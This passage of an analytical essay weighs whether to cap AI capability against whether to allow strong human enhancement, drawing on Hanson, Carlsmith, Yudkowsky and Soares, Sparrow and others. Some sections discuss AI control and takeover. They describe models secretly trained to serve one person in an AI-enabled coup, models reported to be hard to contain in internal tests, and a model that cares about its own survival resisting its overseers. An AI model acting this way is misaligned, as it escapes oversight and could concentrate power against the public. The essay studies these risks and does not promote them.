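This was a fairly lightweight review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR had much more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different section, on AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

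If limited capability is the main thing keeping the risk low, that supports a cap, because making the models more capable would remove that protection before anyone had shown that the safeguards could replace it. It also weakens one argument based on the six comparisons, which is that anyone who would allow strong human enhancement should also allow more capable AI, because AI is easier to control than enhanced people. That argument works only if the extra control is enough, and METR's reviewers doubt that Anthropic has shown this even for its current models.

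### How people restrain one another

We normally control other people without reading their minds. We rely on law and punishment, on everyone's dependence on others, and in the end on the fact that everyone dies.

Punishment works partly by deterrence, which would weaken if enhanced people became much better at avoiding detection. Someone considering a crime weighs the gain against the penalty and the chance of getting caught. If the penalty is ten years in prison and the chance of getting caught is one in two, the expected sentence is five years. If enhancement cut that chance to one in 20, the expected sentence would fall to six months, and courts would have to threaten 100 years to bring it back to five years.

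Even without a court to stop them, brilliant tyrants need other people to grow food, move money and carry out orders, and any of those people can refuse or inform on them. Mortality is the slowest check, but it eventually removes rulers whom nobody could remove.

These checks work fairly well on exceptionally able people. A detective doesn't have to be as clever as the suspect, because the police can combine many people's work and a single mistake may expose the suspect. If a modest number of people gained 30 to 50 IQ points, ordinary law would probably still restrain them. It is much less clear that the law would restrain millions of people far above the human range, who could staff the police and the courts and depend mainly on one another.

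The Roman dictatorship shows how these checks can restrain someone with great formal power, even without access to his thoughts. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, recounts that in an emergency the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus resolved a military crisis in 16 days and immediately resigned. Rost attributes the institution's success to a limited gap in capability, a community that expected dictators to step down, and credible consequences for those who didn't. When such conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to expand and persist.

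Threats, legal penalties and mortality restrain an AI model less than they restrain a person. The threat of deletion can deter only a model that cares about continuing to exist, and such a model would also have a reason to resist its overseers. Fines and prison can make a company more careful, but they don't deter the model. Mortality does little to limit a model, since anyone with a saved copy can restart it.

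Dependence is a more promising check on AI, since models need chips, electricity and people to maintain the data centres. That check will weaken if AI systems and robots take over the maintenance. So for now, enhanced people would be harder to inspect than AI but easier to restrain without inspection. The six comparisons leave out this relevant difference.

### Control that nobody should have over a person

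Suppose scientists could control enhanced people as thoroughly as developers would like to control AI. They would secretly record each enhanced child's thoughts and raise the child in a simulated world. They could suspend the child at any moment, restore an earlier set of memories, and edit the child's values until they were satisfied. Most people would find this monstrous, even if the child were as dangerous as an AI model.

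It is also hard to say what a government should do if the selection went wrong. If a tenth of an enhanced generation turned out to be gifted schemers who wanted to seize power, the government could prosecute those who had committed crimes. For the others, it would have to choose between watching them and something terrible, such as lifelong detention or forced re-education. A company that found the same traits in a model could retrain or delete it, and few people would object.

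This difference concerns which means of control are permissible, not how great the risk is, because a dangerous person is no safer when controlling them would be wrong. The control argument can therefore apply with equal force to both cases, even though the rights of enhanced people add a further consideration in the human case only.

Those rights protect people from what others might do to them once they exist, so they don't count against a ban on creating enhanced embryos, which would not involve editing anyone's thoughts. If overseers may not correct a dangerous person by the means they would use on a model, they have more reason to be careful before creating such a person. Supporters of enhancement can reply that ordinary law would make such means unnecessary. This is a good reply for gains of 30 to 50 points, but nobody has the evidence to support it for gains far beyond the human range.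 Adults who want treatment also have a claim over their own bodies and minds, which anyone defending a ban on treating adults would have to answer.

All of this assumes that AI models have no comparable rights. Amodei points out that people's inability to see what goes on inside models makes it harder to judge whether they are sentient or might deserve rights. If some models do deserve rights, it may be wrong to constantly surveil them and force changes to their values too. If so, developers would have to choose between controlling those models in ways that wrong them and not creating them.

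### Whether authority requires comparable minds

A broader argument is that legitimate authority is possible only between roughly equal minds, so creating much more capable ones, whether AIs or enhanced humans, would threaten it. Rost seems to support this by arguing that theories of governance presuppose "cognitive comparability", a rough parity of cognitive architecture between those who govern and those they govern. Rost applies this to an imagined superintelligent AI with a limited public role, such as checking compliance with a treaty, and doesn't discuss enhanced people.

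Rost's account of accountability could extend to enhanced humans, though. A central bank has to publish information and answer questions from legislators, and politicians can replace its leaders. These checks are largely independent, so a secretive bank may still have to answer to legislators who can judge its results. Rost argues that when an agent's abilities far exceed those of its overseers, all the checks weaken together, because each requires the overseers to evaluate the agent for themselves. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the agent is an AI or a human. If enhanced officials made decisions whose results nobody else could assess, the same checks might fail.

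But the gap would have to be very large. Authority clearly doesn't require equal minds, though it may require minds that can assess one another. Central bankers already know far more about monetary policy than most legislators do, and the system still works. In Rost's terms, a gap is "radical" only once it undermines the checks that work across smaller gaps, and a central banker with an IQ of 150 would hardly do that.

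A mind is also easier to inspect if it works like the inspector's. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't follow because they lack the tools from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with full access. Only the second kind creates a permanent problem for the idea that governments owe citizens reasons they can understand. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a diligent reader can work through it because the judge and the reader have the same kind of mind. Most enhanced people could probably explain their reasoning to others too, if slowly. A superintelligent AI might not be able to, although better interpretability tools might let people follow its reasoning.

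The parity is closer for what Rost, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, calls domination. On Pettit's view, people are unfree if someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if whoever has it is kind and never uses it. The usual remedies are to reform the institution or replace the officials. Neither would remove a capacity that comes from a permanent gap in ability, whether it belongs to a greatly enhanced ruling class or an AI system.

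Even so, Rost's argument is about minds that govern, and a mind can be very capable without governing anyone. Knowing more than other people doesn't give an AI system or an enhanced economist the right to rule them. Rost suggests giving AI authority only where people can judge the outcomes, and having several systems check one another. These limits on use still leave people free to create very capable minds, and they work only if somebody can enforce them. If a mind could take power without holding any office, enforcement would depend on the ability to stop it, which the control argument already requires.

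## Control: whether a more capable mind would have acceptable values

Weak oversight matters less if the mind being overseen wants things that the rest of us can accept. Many people who would cap AI but allow human enhancement rely on this point, expecting enhanced humans to share our values and AI systems not to. If they're right, this is a relevant difference, because the same gap in ability would be much more dangerous with AI than with enhanced humans.

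### Humans as "pre-aligned"

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares take an interest in enhancement because AI is hard to align. They think the problem can be solved, but not by today's researchers, who can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks good, just as alchemists couldn't with recipes for gold. They also think that an AI clever enough to find the solution would be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They would rather make human researchers one or two steps smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, to a level where people notice their own rationalisations and stop being systematically overconfident.

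Yudkowsky and Soares would trust cognitively enhanced researchers because humans come "pre-aligned". In their view, the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else, and modestly enhanced people would keep the same brain architecture and emotions. They believe that even an AI trained to sound like us has a very different mind. The researchers would need to be capable enough to design a superintelligence that stays aligned, but they wouldn't need to become superintelligent themselves. This would take years or decades, so Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development first.

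They concede that it is "entirely reasonable" to worry that such a group might grab power. They expect to manage the problem if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly, and work in an institution with well-designed incentives. So their confidence rests on careful selection and supervision as well as on shared human nature. Adult volunteers can be selected on their past behaviour, but nobody could judge an embryo's altruism for many years.

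Yudkowsky and Soares also invite people who reject enhancement to join them in stopping frontier AI, and to argue later about whether enhancement should be illegal or subsidised. This is a sensible offer to anyone who would limit both technologies, but it does not address the objection of a critic who uses the parity argument to oppose both limits.

### Whether values come from biology or culture

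The six comparisons about oversight come from *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (Millidge, 2025), which also denies that humans have an advantage over AI in values. It points to failings already seen in humans, whose innate drives for survival, power, pleasure and status often set them against the common good. Wealth and power tend to make people worse over time, and some clever people are sociopaths who can plan elaborate betrayals.

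According to Millidge, enhancing humans would be better only if human values needed a biological brain, or if humans had some direct access to them that training could not give a machine. Millidge thinks neither is true. The abstract morals that people most want AI to have are mainly cultural and linguistic. They have some basis in innate rewards, but people mostly learn them from one another. Societies keep them because cooperation depends on them. Language models are trained on a large share of what people have written, which covers these morals in great detail.

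A model might understand human morality without living by it, though, as a historian can explain the honour code of the samurai without any wish to follow it. Children also have to adopt the morals that adults teach them, and all but a few do, probably in part because of innate emotions. A child who hurts a friend usually feels bad about it, which makes the parents' lesson easier to accept. If innate emotions matter in this way, Millidge may still be right that an AI could acquire human values, but it wouldn't follow that an AI is as likely to acquire them as an enhanced child is.

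### The argument from similarity

kh, in *kh's Shortform*, replied to Millidge with a note that also circulates under the title *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. The author, who goes by Kaarel on LessWrong, argues roughly as follows:

1. An entity's values vary fairly smoothly with how the entity is made.
2. Humans who grow up in present societies have fairly good values.
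3. Therefore, somewhat modified humans who grow up in somewhat modified societies will still have fairly good values.

kh makes the same argument about humanity as a whole. AI systems would differ from present people much more than enhanced humans would, and this would be true both at any given date and at any given level of ability. kh compares the process that produced our values to an arrow. We have drawn the target around the place where it landed, so shooting a similar arrow in a similar way is a decent method of hitting the target again. kh accepts that humans and AI systems have a meaningful amount of culture in common, but still regards creating a new kind of mind as a very big step.

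The first premise needs the most support. Suppose that a change of size *d* in someone's make-up shifts their values by at most *L* × *d*. If values up to 10 units away from ours are acceptable and *L* is 2, any change smaller than 5 units is safe. But nobody knows *L*, or how to measure distances in make-up or values. Psychopaths have almost the same genes and brain anatomy as their neighbours and grow up in the same societies, so some small differences in make-up seem to change values a great deal.

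Most people with IQs of 130 to 150 have fairly ordinary values, so for strong enhancement we don't have to rely on the premise alone. We would have to rely on it alone for much larger gains, although kh expects biology to limit how far enhancement can go at first.

Commenters on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* guessed at how values and intelligence are related. One could accept psychopathy in 1% of enhanced people, but not in 10%, because at the lower rate the others could deal with the psychopaths, and because even a psychopath would want the AI alignment problem solved. This commenter would be happy to hand the future to about ten clones of themselves, each with an IQ raised by 30 to 60 points (two to four standard deviations). Each clone would have edits to different genetic variants, so that they wouldn't all go wrong in the same way. Another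 commenter guessed that intelligence slightly reduces power-seeking on average, and had never seen a scientific or statistical argument that intelligence increases it. A third recalled a study that linked high IQ to motivated reasoning, then withdrew the point because the result had not replicated.

If we drew the target around ourselves, the "fairly good values" in the second premise may mean little more than "values like ours". kh thinks careful reflection can improve our values, but is also openly attached to humanity. kh would consider it very bad if enhanced humans walled themselves off and killed everyone else, but "it would still be a human future", which kh thinks is pretty important. That would be no comfort to the victims, and someone who prefers this future to an equally deadly one run by AI is expressing a preference for their own kind rather than predicting which mind would behave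 better.

### Hanson's charge of partiality

Robin Hanson thinks this preference explains much of the fear of AI, because future humans won't share our values either. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that human culture is very plastic, that over the past 100,000 years it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will increase more than 50-fold within the next century or so. At 50 times the present rate, 20 years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years bring now. Many people would then live to see a more powerful generation with values they found alien, and might come into conflict with it.

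Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, makes the same point against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Hanson's paraphrase, their main argument is that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would want ice cream, artificial sweeteners or sex with contraception, so nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful. They add that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. Hanson objects that selection and training also shape our human descendants. If the argument worked, it would show that any large group of changed descendants would kill the smaller group that had stayed the same.

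People who think the two cases differ have told Hanson that AI may change faster than people and that human desires are less pliable. Hanson answers that culture will soon change fast too, and that culture makes people quite pliable. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, raised a related objection in an exchange that Lantz retells in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. She suggested that people's strategies change a lot while core values, such as experiencing happiness, stay much the same. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do.

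This disagreement matters as much for enhancement as for AI. If Grace is right, an enhanced child would inherit the core of our values along with a human body. If Hanson is right, we can infer little from the child's human genome about what they will value at 40. Hanson and Millidge both think culture shapes values more than biology does. If so, the values of enhanced people would depend mostly on the society that raises them.

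In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson goes further and calls AI systems our descendants. Hanson says people are giving them human tendencies such as laughter, love, law and democracy, and that these cultural traits now play most of the role that DNA once did. Hanson compares stopping AI to forbidding people to leave Earth because the settlers' descendants would eventually outnumber those who stayed and might attack them. Hanson argues that natural selection favours helping one's descendants even when they are very strange.

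That last argument is weak, since what natural selection favours is a poor guide to what anyone should want. Barnett reaches a similar conclusion on moral grounds in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he finds it largely arbitrary, from an impartial point of view, to privilege human values over AI values. Parents let their children have some control of the future without requiring them to hold exactly the same values, and Barnett would do the same for AI systems.

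### Carlsmith's reconstruction and criticism

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, sets out Hanson's charge in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans, because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and take property, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
2. Neither belief is true.
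3. So the greater fear of AIs is arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

The argument depends on the second step, which Hanson defends by claiming that AIs will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people hope. Carlsmith finds the first claim under-argued, since an AI might fit smoothly into a human job without having anything like human values. Hanson also expects laws and social incentives to restrain AIs as they restrain people, but those incentives may stop working if AIs hold most of the hard power.

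Carlsmith takes the claim about future humans more seriously but doesn't accept all of it. Hanson may overestimate how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by our values if they had time to think about them. But if human values will drift until the future is worthless by our standards, anyone who cares about that future has a reason to steer the values of future people as well as those of AIs. Hanson's premises restore the parity, but they don't settle whether to worry about both cases or neither.

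Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that this is a bad test, because almost any being would be glad to have been created with its own values, even one that wanted to maximise suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after reflection. Perhaps Aristotle could have come to see that slavery is wrong, in which case he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. But Hanson denies that reasoning drives most changes in values, so he can't assume that the Greeks would have come to approve of ours, or that we would come to approve of our descendants'.

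Still, Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling what future people value. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Parents who choose between embryos similarly decide who will exist without altering anyone's mind. Carlsmith notes that current AI training, by contrast, doesn't create a mind from scratch and raises much more serious worries about brainwashing.

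Cultural drift would also happen without enhancement, so it counts against enhancement only if cleverer people would change their culture faster, or in worse directions, than we would. The same test applies to AI that developers have successfully aligned. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* points out that such AI could still make values drift faster by speeding up everything else.

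### The fragility of value

According to Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism*, Yudkowsky thinks even a small difference in values could be disastrous because value is fragile. In Yudkowsky's view, a future shaped by goals that lack just one part of human values may be worth almost nothing. For example, a mind without boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever, and one that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone into machines that simulate a pleasant life.

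The closest thing to a formal argument for this is called extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong measure of value mostly agrees with the true measure among ordinary options, so choosing by it does little harm. An extremely powerful optimiser searches a much larger set of options, including very strange ones on which the two measures disagree. The option that scores highest on the wrong measure may then be no better, by the true measure, than one picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter have no value to anyone.

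Nothing in this argument depends on the optimiser being an AI. Carlsmith gives the example of two human moral views that are close relatives. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, minus suffering. Negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Here are five possible outcomes with invented amounts of each:

| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Classical score | Negative score |
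|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present world | 100 | 40 | 60 | −40 |
| Cheap painkillers for everyone | 105 | 30 | 75 | −30 |
| Widespread famine | 80 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| Galaxies full of bliss | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | −1,000 |
| No living things | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the first three outcomes are possible, the two utilitarians rank them in the same order and could run a charity together. But if either gains the power to bring about any of the five, the best outcome for one is the worst for the other. The classical utilitarian would fill the galaxies with bliss, and the negative utilitarian would end all life.

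The clash depends on the 1,000 units of suffering. If the classical utilitarian could create the same bliss without any suffering, the negative utilitarian would have no objection. Some differences in values therefore leave room for a future that suits both sides, but others may not. Carlsmith also imagines classical utilitarians who disagree slightly about the best kind of pleasure and each want to fill the universe with their own version. If value is fragile enough, each would regard the other's future as worthless.

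People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, and Carlsmith says it would be convenient if most of them came to agree after reflecting for long enough, but that nobody has yet defended this hypothesis. Some of Carlsmith's friends accept the pleasure machines that Yudkowsky considers a catastrophe. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its values, so its values could end up almost anywhere as it reflects. Carlsmith asks why the same wouldn't happen to humans. Someone who took this reasoning to its limit would trust only themselves with the future, and perhaps not even themselves after falling in love or reading a good book, since either might change their values.

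Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many humans would do far better with the future than an AI that wanted only paperclips. Value may also be less fragile than the argument assumes. Grace points out that a human face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet AI systems trained to produce faces almost never leave out the nose. A system that learns human values from data might not leave out boredom either. But this defence applies to AI as well as to humans, since it suggests that approximately human values might be good enough.

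Someone who wants to use values to break the parity therefore needs a tolerance for differences in values that includes enhanced humans but excludes AI. There may well be one, because humans probably differ from AI systems more than from one another. But showing this requires evidence about how different AI values are and how much difference matters, and the fragility argument provides neither. The argument from similarity doesn't provide this evidence either, because it concerns how far values would move when people's make-up changes. If value is fragile, even a slight move could ruin the future once the enhanced person had enough power.

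Carlsmith suggests that much of the problem lies in the power to rearrange the universe. People have never had exactly the same values, and they have lived together partly because nobody has had that power. On this view, Yudkowsky and Soares are safer relying on slow enhancement and good institutions than on humans being pre-aligned. A balance of power isn't sufficient unless somebody with decent values has enough power to protect humans. If AIs that wanted only staples shared the world with AIs that wanted only thumbtacks, neither group would have any reason to keep humans alive.

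### Partiality for humanity

Hanson treats partiality as a fault, but people are often partial without doing anything wrong. Most of us think a man may save his drowning brother before two strangers. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) ask whether we can justifiably be partial to humanity in a similar way. If so, someone could oppose replacing humans with AI even if the AI had excellent values.

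The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that someone's being human was in itself a reason to help them. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without needing to know more. Pugh and colleagues doubt that we react this way because the people inside are human. Few people would make the same effort for humans who were permanently unconscious, so we are probably responding to the fact that those inside are persons, beings with capacities such as self-awareness and autonomy. They think that if we had to choose between saving a permanently unconscious human and a kind extraterrestrial person, we should save the extraterrestrial.

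But if both were persons, it seems permissible to save the human. Pugh and colleagues explain this by humans' shared history, during which our species developed the capacities that make us persons. Basing partiality for humanity on this valuable relationship, and not on biological category alone, is meant to distinguish it from racism. A companion paper, *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who adds that the shared history must have produced something good. For example, what two former SS soldiers did together doesn't justify either in favouring the other.

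Reasons of this kind are fairly weak. They can break a tie between two persons, but they can't justify treating a non-human person badly. Pugh and colleagues think they would be outweighed if people needed enhancement to prevent a catastrophe, and Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers for that purpose. Partiality may count for more when people are deciding which beings to create, because a being that never exists isn't harmed. According to the companion paper, partiality may then justify refusing to replace humans with superior successors, even if replacing them would be better from an impartial point of view.

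Enhanced people still belong to our group as long as they continue human history. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* argues that enhancement within the normal human range is unlikely to break that continuity, but a sudden and radical change might. Gradual change can preserve continuity even when the end result is very different, just as an old man is the same person as the boy he was because each stage of his life connects to the next.

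AI systems are harder to classify. They learn from human culture, so Hanson could say that they continue our history. But they took no part in the long development of human capacities that, for Pugh and colleagues, makes the relationship special. Dogs don't have that relationship with us either, although they have lived with us for thousands of years. Pugh and colleagues admit that their account needs more defence, and that without it partiality for humanity may just be prejudice in favour of our own species. Someone who accepts the account can reject AI successors and still welcome a generation with an average IQ of 150. They would also have a reason to oppose a sudden leap to people far beyond the human range, even if those people were kind.

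## Concentration of power

A very capable mind with ordinary human values could still be dangerous if it made a few people much more powerful than everyone else. This worry doesn't depend on how strange the mind is, so it might seem to apply equally to AI and enhanced humans. But people use "concentration of power" to mean at least three things: unequal access, where some people get a benefit that others can't afford; a positional race, where everyone tries to get ahead of everyone else and nobody ends up ahead; and rule by a small group that no longer needs anyone else's consent.

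Unequal access to AI is easy to confuse with concentration of power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, puts both in a single category, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". It covers both poorer countries that fall behind for lack of AI and companies that sell personal data to a government for surveillance. Either problem can occur without the other, and they need different remedies. Cheaper access to AI would help the poorer country, but a government could still spy on citizens who all had excellent AI.

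### The inequality objection

Most objections to enhancement on grounds of inequality are about access. Veit (2018), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. Human enhancement makes existing inequalities worse.
2. Inequality is bad for society.
3. Governments should prohibit new technologies that are bad for society.
4. Therefore, governments should prohibit human enhancement.

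Veit disputes all three premises, and answers the first with evidence that modafinil helps people with high cognitive ability less and may even make the most intelligent perform worse. If everyone took it, the gap in performance would probably narrow. More expensive enhancements might still spread widely if they raised people's earnings, because banks would lend for them as they do for education, and some employers would pay.

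The modafinil evidence concerns a cheap drug with modest effects, so it is weak evidence about a genetic procedure that adds 50 IQ points and costs as much as a house. Loans don't fully solve the problem of unequal access. A poor family might have to spend years repaying what a rich family could pay at once, and a bank might not lend for a procedure on an embryo, since the child won't earn anything for two decades.

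Veit disputes the second premise, arguing that the benefits of enhancement could outweigh the harm from inequality. A single enhanced scientist might find a cure that helps millions of people, and few patients would object to a surgeon taking a drug that improved concentration during a long operation. Veit also doubts that enhanced people would discriminate against the unenhanced, since they usually couldn't tell who was enhanced. This argument is weak because an employer who hires on test scores can exclude most unenhanced applicants without knowing who they are.

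Veit's case against prohibition is stronger. A ban would encourage a black market, where prices would be higher and only the rich could afford enhancement. It would also have to cover the whole world, or wealthy parents could travel to a country that allowed the procedure. It is also unclear what a court should do with someone who already has an illegal enhancement, since forced brain surgery would be a monstrous punishment. Veit prefers something between a ban and an open market, such as subsidies or free access for poor families.

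Veit defends only enhancements that we can expect to improve the recipient's life, such as better memory, self-discipline or patience. Veit deliberately leaves out general intelligence, suspecting that gains beyond some point could make people less happy. So the conclusion doesn't straightforwardly cover strong enhancement. But the objections to prohibition don't depend on this definition, and they also apply to a 50-point gain.

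The inequality objection is no better as an argument for capping AI than for restricting enhancement, since copying a model for another customer is much easier than treating another patient. If subsidies are a better answer than prohibition for enhancement, they should usually be better for AI too, as long as the only complaint is that some people can't afford access.

### Spreading an innovation by policy

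Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009), in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, take unequal access more seriously than Veit does, but they too prefer to spread useful innovations. They imagine that enhanced people develop complex and very productive economic cooperation. Anyone without the enhancement could take part only poorly, or not at all, and would become "the newly disabled". Just as a courthouse without a ramp excludes people in wheelchairs, an economy designed for enhanced minds would exclude everyone else. This could be unjust even if the excluded people lived comfortably.

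They compare prohibition with creating innovations that reduce injustice and with spreading existing ones. They think prohibition would probably fail, because nobody can reliably predict how an innovation will affect justice and research banned in one country tends to move to another. Spreading innovations has a good record by comparison. Their examples include vaccines and literacy, and they describe literacy as an extremely valuable cognitive enhancement.

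Their proposal is a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which member states would set up by treaty. It would work in stages:

1. The institute puts an innovation that is spreading too slowly on a watchlist and privately notifies its producer.
2. If access doesn't improve, the institute issues a public warning.
3. If that fails too, the institute's assembly can authorise compulsory licences, which let other firms make the product without the patent holder's permission.
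4. The licences cover particular countries for a limited time, perhaps one to ten years, and the institute pays the patent holder a fair price.

Buchanan and colleagues expect the threat of a compulsory licence alone to persuade most producers to lower their prices. But a licence helps only where the obstacle to access is monopoly pricing. It could make a patented memory drug cheap, but it wouldn't provide the surgeons needed to put in a million implants. A licence to run an AI model would similarly be of little use to a country without enough chips. It would also give the country all of the model's capabilities, including ones its government might use against its own citizens.

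### A race that leaves everyone worse off

The case for subsidies and licences depends on wider access to the technology being good, which it may not be in a positional race. Suppose ten equally able people apply for a job worth £100,000 more to each of them than the alternative. Each has a one in ten chance, so the expected gain is £10,000. An enhancement costs £5,000 and makes an applicant three times as likely to get the job as an unenhanced rival.

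If only one applicant enhances, their chance rises to three in 12. That is worth £25,000, or £20,000 after paying for the enhancement. If nine enhance and one holds out, the holdout's chance falls to one in 28, which is worth about £3,600. Enhancing too would bring the holdout's chance back to one in ten, which is worth £5,000 after the cost.

| What the other nine do | Your expected gain if you don't enhance | Your expected gain if you enhance |
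|---|---|---|
| None of them enhances | £10,000 | £20,000 |
| All of them enhance | £3,600 | £5,000 |

Each of the ten gains by enhancing, whatever the others do. But if all ten enhance, each expects £5,000 instead of £10,000, and there is still only one job. A subsidy wouldn't help, because the ten would have to pay the same £50,000 in taxes. A ban would restore everyone to £10,000, but anyone who obeyed while the other nine cheated would expect only £3,600.

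The example assumes that the enhancement's only benefit is an advantage over rivals. But intelligence is only partly a positional good, one whose value to its holder depends on having more of it than others. If the enhancement also gave each person other benefits worth more than £5,000, everyone would end up better off despite the race. Customers might benefit too, since whoever got the job would probably do it better. Veit points out that competition in most professions isn't a zero-sum game.

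In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) argues that a race could be harmful even if people wanted enhancement for its own sake. He supposes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so the best one available looks clumsy within five years. Many enhancements couldn't be updated. A child selected as an embryo is stuck with the genetic knowledge of that year, and a brain implant might work only if inserted while the brain was still developing. Each cohort would therefore be on top only briefly before a younger, better-enhanced one overtook it. People are now at their peak relative to others for perhaps 20 to 30 years, but Sparrow thinks this could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties.

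Suppose one of the ten applicants later competes for a similar job against nine younger people whose enhancement is three times as effective as the old one. The older applicant's chance is three in 84, or one in 28, which is the same chance the holdout had without enhancement.

Sparrow argues that public funding wouldn't solve the problem because, even where re-enhancement was medically possible, the state would have to provide it to the whole population every few years. Sparrow concludes that people might reasonably want to ban enhancements that can't be updated, even though the same people would choose them if available. Sparrow doesn't claim that any particular enhancement meets the conditions for a ban. If the technology took decades to improve noticeably, its users would decline at a tolerable pace.

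One objection is that cleverer young people would make everyone richer, including their elders. Sparrow accepts that this might happen, and credits Buchanan with the related point that some enhancements become more valuable as more people have them. But Sparrow doubts that the gains would be shared widely, and thinks people who were richer in absolute terms might still be unhappy about their low status. The weight of Sparrow's concern depends on how fast enhancements would improve. Rapid progress is conceivable, because genetic prediction could get better without waiting for selected children to grow up, but nobody has yet produced a cohort with strong enhancement.

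AI fits Sparrow's assumption about speed much better, since AI companies often replace their best models within months. A business that uses AI can switch to the new model, so obsolescence harms the workers who compete with it. A translator who loses work to each new model is in much the same position as someone with an old enhancement, because neither can update their brain. A translator who uses the model as a tool is better off, because they can switch to the new version too.

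So anyone who would ban rapidly improving embryo enhancements for Sparrow's reason also has a reason to slow AI down, at least where it replaces people more than it assists them. Like transition costs, this reason supports slowing AI but not stopping it.

### Rule by a small group

A more serious possibility is that a few people could use superior ability to rule everyone else. Veit quotes Bostrom and Roache's worry that an enhanced elite might gain "socially significant amounts of power" through higher incomes, better planning and greater influence over others. Veit replies that other outcomes, such as employers providing enhancements to their staff, are at least as likely. That isn't very reassuring, since permanent domination could matter a great deal even if it were much less likely than those outcomes.

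An enhanced elite, like any tyrant, would still need help from people who could refuse, unless it was large enough to run an army and a government by itself. AI might remove that need by doing the work of soldiers and officials, whom the leaders of a coup would otherwise have to persuade. *AI-enabled coups*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power.

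Suppose a plot needs 50 people, each with an independent 5% chance of informing the authorities. The chance that nobody informs is about 8%. If AI can replace all but three of them, that chance rises to about 86%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence one another and choose people they trust, but they show how much protection comes from needing many people's cooperation.

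Forethought describes three ways the danger could arise. The head of a company or state might openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him or her. Someone might secretly train a model to serve their interests, and it could still do so after other institutions, including the army, had started to use it. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, weapons design or hacking.

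There is now some evidence of a gap in access. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios news report based on more than two dozen sources. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some people see this as a solution, with outsiders getting access through particular products for science or business. Others think the companies should stop training new models.

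Mills doesn't report that anyone at either company is planning to seize power, and a model that excels at mathematics may not help much in a coup. But if companies keep their best models to themselves for safety reasons, the gap between them and everyone else will grow. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The remark was about safety in general, but it also applies to a company's own leaders, who could misuse a model without releasing it.

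Another problem with treating exclusive access as power is that whoever has access may not be able to control the AI. The sources told Mills that the strongest models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argues that someone who uses AI to seize power would probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily get humans to keep it in check at the same time. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but if the plotter went ahead, everyone else would be exposed to it too.

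*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a similar point about institutions: a government can gain control at the people's expense, but everyone can also lose control at once. It cites a 2025 estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. A fault in a few services could therefore affect many firms. But a large market share doesn't show that anyone could stage a coup. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that to show concentration would lead to catastrophe, one also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

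### Who owns the ability

Supporters of enhancement can reply that enhanced people control how their abilities are used, whereas an AI's abilities are controlled by whoever runs it. If a general ordered the 1,000 enhanced people to design weapons for a coup, some would probably refuse and some might warn the public. If the general ran the 1,000 copies instead, none would refuse unless the model had been trained to, and whoever controlled the training could undo that.

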